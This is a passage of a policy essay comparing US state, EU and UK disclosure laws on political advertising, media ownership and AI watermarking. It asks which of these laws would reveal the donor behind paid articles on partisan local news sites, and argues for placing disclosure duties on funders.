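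Alaska's November 2026 vote against repealing its 2020 campaign finance rules is weak evidence of what Alaskans think about donor disclosure. The same measure would have ended ranked-choice voting and open primaries, which its title listed first, according to the Alaska Attorney General's *24ESEG Updated Ballot Language* (2026). Voters rejected it by about 53.5% to 46.5% in the unofficial count that Percival (2026) reported in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*.

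### Tracing the money in Arizona

Arizona puts most of the work on the group that spends the money. Its Voters' Right to Know Act passed in 2022 with 72% of the vote, according to the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Montenegro v. Fontes* (2026). The Arizona Supreme Court's *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The group tells donors that it may spend their money on campaign media and may have to disclose their names. It then waits 21 days, unless a donor consents sooner in writing. Donors can refuse.
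2. Once the group has spent more than $50,000 on media in statewide races, or more than $25,000 in others, it must file a report. The report names the original source of every contribution above $5,000 and any intermediaries who passed on that much.
3. A donor of more than $5,000 must identify anyone who supplied more than $2,500 of the money, if the group asks in writing. The donor has ten days to answer, according to the Arizona Legislature's *16-972. Campaign media spending; transfer records; written notice; donor opt-out*.
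4. The group's ads must name its three largest original sources.

The Arizona Supreme Court found a gap in the third step because nothing expressly requires the group to ask for the information. A group that has to report original sources has good reason to ask, but Alaska's rule is safer because the group receives the information with the money.

The court ruled in June 2026 on a challenge by two conservative nonprofits and two anonymous donors. Four of the seven justices refused to strike down the Act as a whole but let the challengers try to prove that it violates their own right to speak freely under Arizona's constitution. Legislative leaders can pursue a separate claim that the Act violates the separation of powers, according to the Center for Arizona Policy's *Victory as Arizona Supreme Court Allows Prop 211 Challenge to Proceed*.

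The Act looks well suited to the $200,000 of ads in the example. The ads support a candidate within six months of an election, which the Act covers even without express advocacy, and they cost four times the threshold. The group would have to report who gave the $1 million, and that donor's name would probably appear on the ads.

The articles would probably not require disclosure. The Arizona Legislature's *16-971. Definitions* exempts news stories, commentary and editorials by a website that no candidate, party or political action committee owns or operates. Even without that exemption, spending $50,000 on articles would not exceed the $50,000 threshold. If the commission accepted the FEC's view that promoting articles is part of a news outlet's work, the ads would not require disclosure either.

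The company could also claim that it bought the ads with its own money. The Act doesn't cover an organization that spends only its "business income", which includes money earned in ordinary commercial transactions, and the company earned $600,000 by selling media services. The commission would then have to show that the group was really paying for the ads, which is hard to do from a vague invoice.

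Arizona closed this gap for individuals by excluding money that someone receives to influence an election from its definition of "personal monies". Its definition of business income has no such exception. Adding one would close off what may be the easiest way to hide the original source of the money. Alaska has a similar problem, because a company that sells services can count as the true source of the money it gives.

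### Publishers that name their owners

Since August 2025 the European Media Freedom Act has required media outlets in the EU to tell their audiences who owns them. Article 6 covers the outlet's legal name, any owner with enough shares to influence its decisions, and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Complying takes a publisher very little work, because it already has this information. Under such a rule, Local Report would have had to name the people who owned or controlled its Florida company.

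In the example, all 40 sites would name the company and its owners, but they wouldn't have to name the group, because it is a client rather than an owner. The Act also makes outlets disclose each year what they earn from state advertising, but not what they earn from private political groups. A funder who wanted to stay hidden would therefore do better to become an outlet's client than to buy the outlet.

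American law rarely requires anything similar online. In the Courier case, the FEC doubted that its registration and reporting provisions made an outlet's owner liable. But Alaska requires notices on some groups' own websites. According to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of campaign ad disclosure statements* (2026), the court unanimously upheld small fines in February 2026 against the Alaska Policy Forum over news releases, opinion pieces and a video on its website. All of them opposed ranked-choice voting, which was on the state ballot in 2020.

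A rule like Alaska's might cover the articles on the 40 sites, which the FEC's disclaimer rule would miss. But such a rule can also catch a group that wasn't hiding, as it did the Alaska Policy Forum. The forum had embedded a national coalition's video on its site. The regulator cleared the coalition but told the forum to register, report donors and add notices. In July, the forum asked the US Supreme Court to hear its case. It argues in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that it never mentioned the ballot measure and had begun criticizing ranked-choice voting before the measure qualified.

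### Platforms that open their books

Washington State requires everyone who sells political advertising, from small print shops to the world's largest companies, to disclose information about it, according to the Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Washington state Supreme Court affirms $25M judgment against Facebook* (2026). Sellers must keep the records for five years and let anyone inspect them. A platform that sends them electronically must do so within two business days.

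According to the Washington Supreme Court's *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a platform's ad records must include the buyer's name and address, the exact cost, how and when the buyer paid, which audience the ad targeted and reached, and how many times the ad appeared. The platform must also record any AI it supplied to make synthetic media for the ad. Meta's public archive contains much of this, but it shows costs only as ranges and leaves out details such as the buyer's street address.

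Only the platform can supply some of these facts. A campaign knows which voters it wanted to reach, for example, but Meta knows who saw the ad.

Three people made 12 requests to Meta, which conceded that its answers broke the law. The trial judge found that 411 ads had each been the subject of two incomplete responses, counted 822 violations, and imposed the maximum of $10,000 for each. He then tripled the total because he found the violations intentional:

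822 × $10,000 × 3 = $24,660,000

Legal costs brought the judgment to about $35.2 million. The state's expert had estimated that Meta could comply by adding a Washington section to its archive for about $200,000. The judgment was roughly 176 times that estimate. Meta's expert replied that people would have to keep reviewing ads to identify the political ones, but he didn't estimate the cost.

In June 2026 six of the nine justices agreed that Meta was liable. Three of them applied exacting scrutiny, and the other three would have applied a more lenient test because selling ads is commercial. The remaining three justices wanted a trial on how burdensome the law is. A different group of six accepted the trial judge's way of counting violations, but there was no majority to uphold or reverse the penalty, so the penalty stood. Meta relied on *McManus*, the ruling against Maryland's law, but the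 lead opinion noted that *McManus* concerned news outlets and expressly left social media aside.

The dispute continues. In October a Washington judge paused an order requiring Meta to comply fully, according to Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid*, and in November Meta asked the US Supreme Court to take the case (*Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

Meta's strongest argument is that platforms have less reason than political groups to put up with disclosure rules. A political group wants to win and will usually accept some paperwork to advertise, but a platform earns little from any one state's political ads and may stop selling them. Meta's *Application to the Hon. Elena Kagan for an Extension of Time* (2026) notes that Meta, Google and Yahoo all did so in Washington in 2018. The company argues that this hurts candidates who can't afford television ads.

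The lead opinion answered that Meta chose the ban and that the law stops nobody from speaking. That may be a good constitutional answer, but it does little to help an unknown legislative candidate who needs cheap ads. Political ads have kept appearing on Meta's services in Washington anyway, so a ban may mostly deter advertisers who admit that their ads are political.

In the example, Meta's records would show that the company spent exactly $200,000 and which voters saw the ads. They would contain nothing about the articles' cost, the group or the donor. But Washington's duty might also apply to the company. The state's definition of a commercial advertiser includes anyone who sells the service of communicating messages through paid digital communications, and a company that sells articles to political clients fits that description quite well. Unless it could claim to be a news outlet, the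 company might have to tell anyone who asked who had bought the articles and for how much.

### Toolmakers that mark their output

California's AI Transparency Act (2024) applies to makers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free tool for recognizing their system's output and let users add a visible label. They must also embed a hidden mark that contains the company, the system, the date and time, and a unique identifier. A 2025 amendment moved the Act's start date to August 2, 2026, and requires large platforms, starting in 2027, to tell users about such marks.

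The Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it would require no disclosure about the $50,000 of articles. If the company used AI to make pictures for its ads, the marks would identify the AI tool's maker but not the company, the group or the donor. The Act also bars the recognition tool from showing personal information about whoever made the content.

California could extend the Act to text, but operators can often remove a mark from an article by having a second model paraphrase it. They can also download an open model and run it on their own computers without marking the text.

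A toolmaker knows who holds each account, and it may keep what customers type. A state could therefore require it to report anyone who orders hundreds of articles about a candidate. To comply, the toolmaker would have to examine what everyone writes, including reporters, novelists and campaign volunteers. In the example, it would learn only that one of the company's employees had asked for the articles.

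### Duties that follow the payment

American broadcasting law has divided the duty among several parties since 1960, after a scandal over record companies that secretly paid disc jockeys to play their songs. Anyone who pays a station's employee or a program's producer to include something on the air must disclose the payment, and so must the person who takes the money. The station must then tell the audience who paid. Someone who conceals a payment risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

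The station must make a reasonable effort to find out about payments. But in 2022 the D.C. Circuit struck down an FCC rule that made stations search federal databases to check whether customers who rented airtime were acting for foreign governments. The court held that the statute requires stations to ask their employees and customers, but not to investigate them independently.

If Congress applied the same system to news sites, the group would have to tell the company that it was paying for articles, and the company would have to name the group on all 40 sites. Readers still wouldn't learn the donor's name. In 2014 FCC staff dismissed complaints against television stations for not naming the wealthy donors behind several political committees' ads.

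The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. The sponsor must declare that an ad is political and identify itself and whoever controls it. Companies that help prepare or place the ad pass this information to the publisher, which must label the ad with the sponsor's name. The publisher also provides a longer notice stating the amount spent and whether the money came from inside the EU.

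The regulation exempts editorial content unless a third party specifically pays for it, a distinction that closely fits Metric Media's business. In the example, readers of all 40 sites would see the group's name if it had bought the articles, but might not if it owned the sites and paid only their general costs, as One Nation does. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU before the regulation took effect, much as they had in Washington State.

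Britain has required "imprints" on digital political material since November 2023. An imprint gives the name and address of the promoter (the person who causes the material to be published) and of anyone on whose behalf the promoter acts. Anyone who pays to advertise political material must include one all year round. For unpaid posts, the duty falls only on parties, candidates, elected officials and certain registered campaigners. The law is meant to keep the imprint attached when people share the material.

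The ads in the example would therefore need to name both the company and the group. Unless the group was a registered campaigner, the articles would probably need no imprint, because the company would be publishing them on its own sites.

| Law, applied to the example | What the public would learn | Where a funder could break the chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alaska's donor rules | The donor's name and the $1 million gift, in a report; probably the donor's name on the ads | The donor claims that the gift had no electoral purpose |
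| Arizona's Act | The donor's name, in a report and on the ads | The company claims to spend its own income, or the sites' news exemption covers the ads |
| European Media Freedom Act | The owners of the 40 sites | The group stays a client and never becomes an owner |
| Washington's advertising law | The ads' buyer, exact cost and audience; possibly the group's payment to the company | A shell company buys the ads |
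| California's AI Transparency Act | Which AI system made any pictures in the ads | The company uses only text, or a model without marks |
| US broadcasting rules, if they covered websites | The group's name on each article it bought | The group pays for general services |
| EU political advertising regulation | The group, whoever controls it and what it spent | The group owns the sites and pays their general costs |
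| UK imprints | The company and the group, on the ads | The company relies on unpaid posts and its own sites |

### Why start with the funder

Only the Alaska and Arizona laws would reach the donor, and both put duties on the people who supply or spend political money. The group in the example knows who gave it $1 million and why it hired the company. The company knows about the $600,000 but may never have heard of the donor, and Meta knows only who paid for the ads.

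Funders also benefit most from secrecy, because an article persuades partly by seeming independent. It is fair that they bear the burden of disclosure. A group that cares about an election is also less likely than a platform to stop speaking because it has to file a disclosure form.

A duty on funders also avoids the question of whether a website is a news organization, which has caused the FEC so much trouble. A regulator would ask whether a group had paid for material about a candidate, regardless of whether it appeared in a real newspaper, a fake one or an ordinary ad. Arizona gave up some of this advantage when it exempted spending on news stories. A better exemption would protect a newsroom's own costs but not an outside client's payment for a particular article.

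Many people who give to a nonprofit's general fund don't know that it will pay for articles about a candidate. Naming only donors who earmarked their money for election messages would protect these donors, but that test is easy to avoid. Arizona's notice and 21-day wait are better because donors learn how their money might be used and can refuse.

An opt-out has its own weakness, because money is interchangeable. Suppose the group also has $600,000 from 150 people who gave $4,000 each. The large donor opts out, and the group spends that donor's $1 million on rent and salaries. It uses the smaller gifts to pay the company. Each is below Arizona's $5,000 threshold, so the group names no donors in its report.

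A legislature could instead attribute spending to all donors in proportion to their gifts. The company's $600,000 is 37.5% of the group's $1.6 million, so $375,000 would count as the large donor's. But the group would have to name a donor who had expressly refused to support the articles, and courts would probably dislike that requirement. The opt-out seems better, even though it leaves some money undisclosed.

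Harassment of donors is a more serious worry. The Arizona Capitol Times reported that Arizona's challengers cited the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 as evidence of a "retaliatory environment". Thresholds address this worry for small donors. Alaska, for example, requires nothing from someone who gives a group $2,000 or less in a year.

Larger donors need an exemption, and Arizona's is narrow. It protects donors if disclosure would create a serious risk of physical harm to them or their families, but not if they expect to lose a job or face a boycott. Arizona could adopt the broader exemption from *Buckley*, which also covers harassment and reprisals. The Goldwater Institute's *Arizona Supreme Court Allows Donor Privacy Challenge to Proceed* (2026) presents the June ruling as recognizing that donors don't surrender their privacy by supporting a cause. That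 overstates the ruling, which left the whole Act in force, but litigation over the remaining claim may show how much danger a donor has to prove.

Intermediaries can also hide the original source. If the donor first gave the $1 million to another nonprofit, the group would know only that nonprofit's name for certain. Alaska requires whoever passes on the money to pass on the source's name with it. Arizona adds up what a donor gives directly and through others, so a donor can't lawfully stay below the threshold by splitting a gift among several groups. Neither method works if someone along the way lies, but a false statement is a violation an investigator can pursue, while an unexplained transfer between nonprofits often isn't.

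If the funder only filed a report, readers of the 40 sites would still not see who had paid for the articles. The publisher would also have to print what the funder had declared. This would cost little, because the software that puts an article on 40 sites can also put a notice above it. The publisher's duty, like a broadcaster's, could be limited to asking the client who was paying and printing the answer. That is much less than Maryland required of newspapers, and the duty would fall on a company that had chosen to sell its news columns.

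### The case against any new duty

Business and nonprofit groups argue that campaign finance law already restricts too much discussion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Alaska Policy Forum v. Alaska Public Offices Commission* (2026) describes the Chamber's request that the Supreme Court distinguish election advocacy from discussion of issues, which the Chamber believes the law should not burden. An article that praises a governor's record on crime is hard to classify as one or the other, so a group that fears a penalty might not publish it.

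New duties may also weigh most on people who weren't hiding. The regulator easily found the Alaska Policy Forum, which published under its own name, while nobody has publicly established who funded Local Report. A new federal duty would have achieved little in the 2026 midterms, when the FEC couldn't penalize anyone under existing ones. Congress might reasonably focus on restoring the FEC's ability to penalize violations, since few people visit pink slime sites and most articles probably change few minds.

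Better enforcement would not help with the $1 million example, however, because in a federal race the donor, the group and the company would all have obeyed the law. Voters also cannot count on Meta's voluntary archive, since Meta can change it or stop selling political ads.

The objections are convincing against a duty on toolmakers, which would burden millions of writers without revealing any funder. They are also strong against requiring every small website to name its owners. They are much weaker when a political group buys an article from a site that calls itself independent, because both parties know about the payment and one line above the article would tell readers about it.
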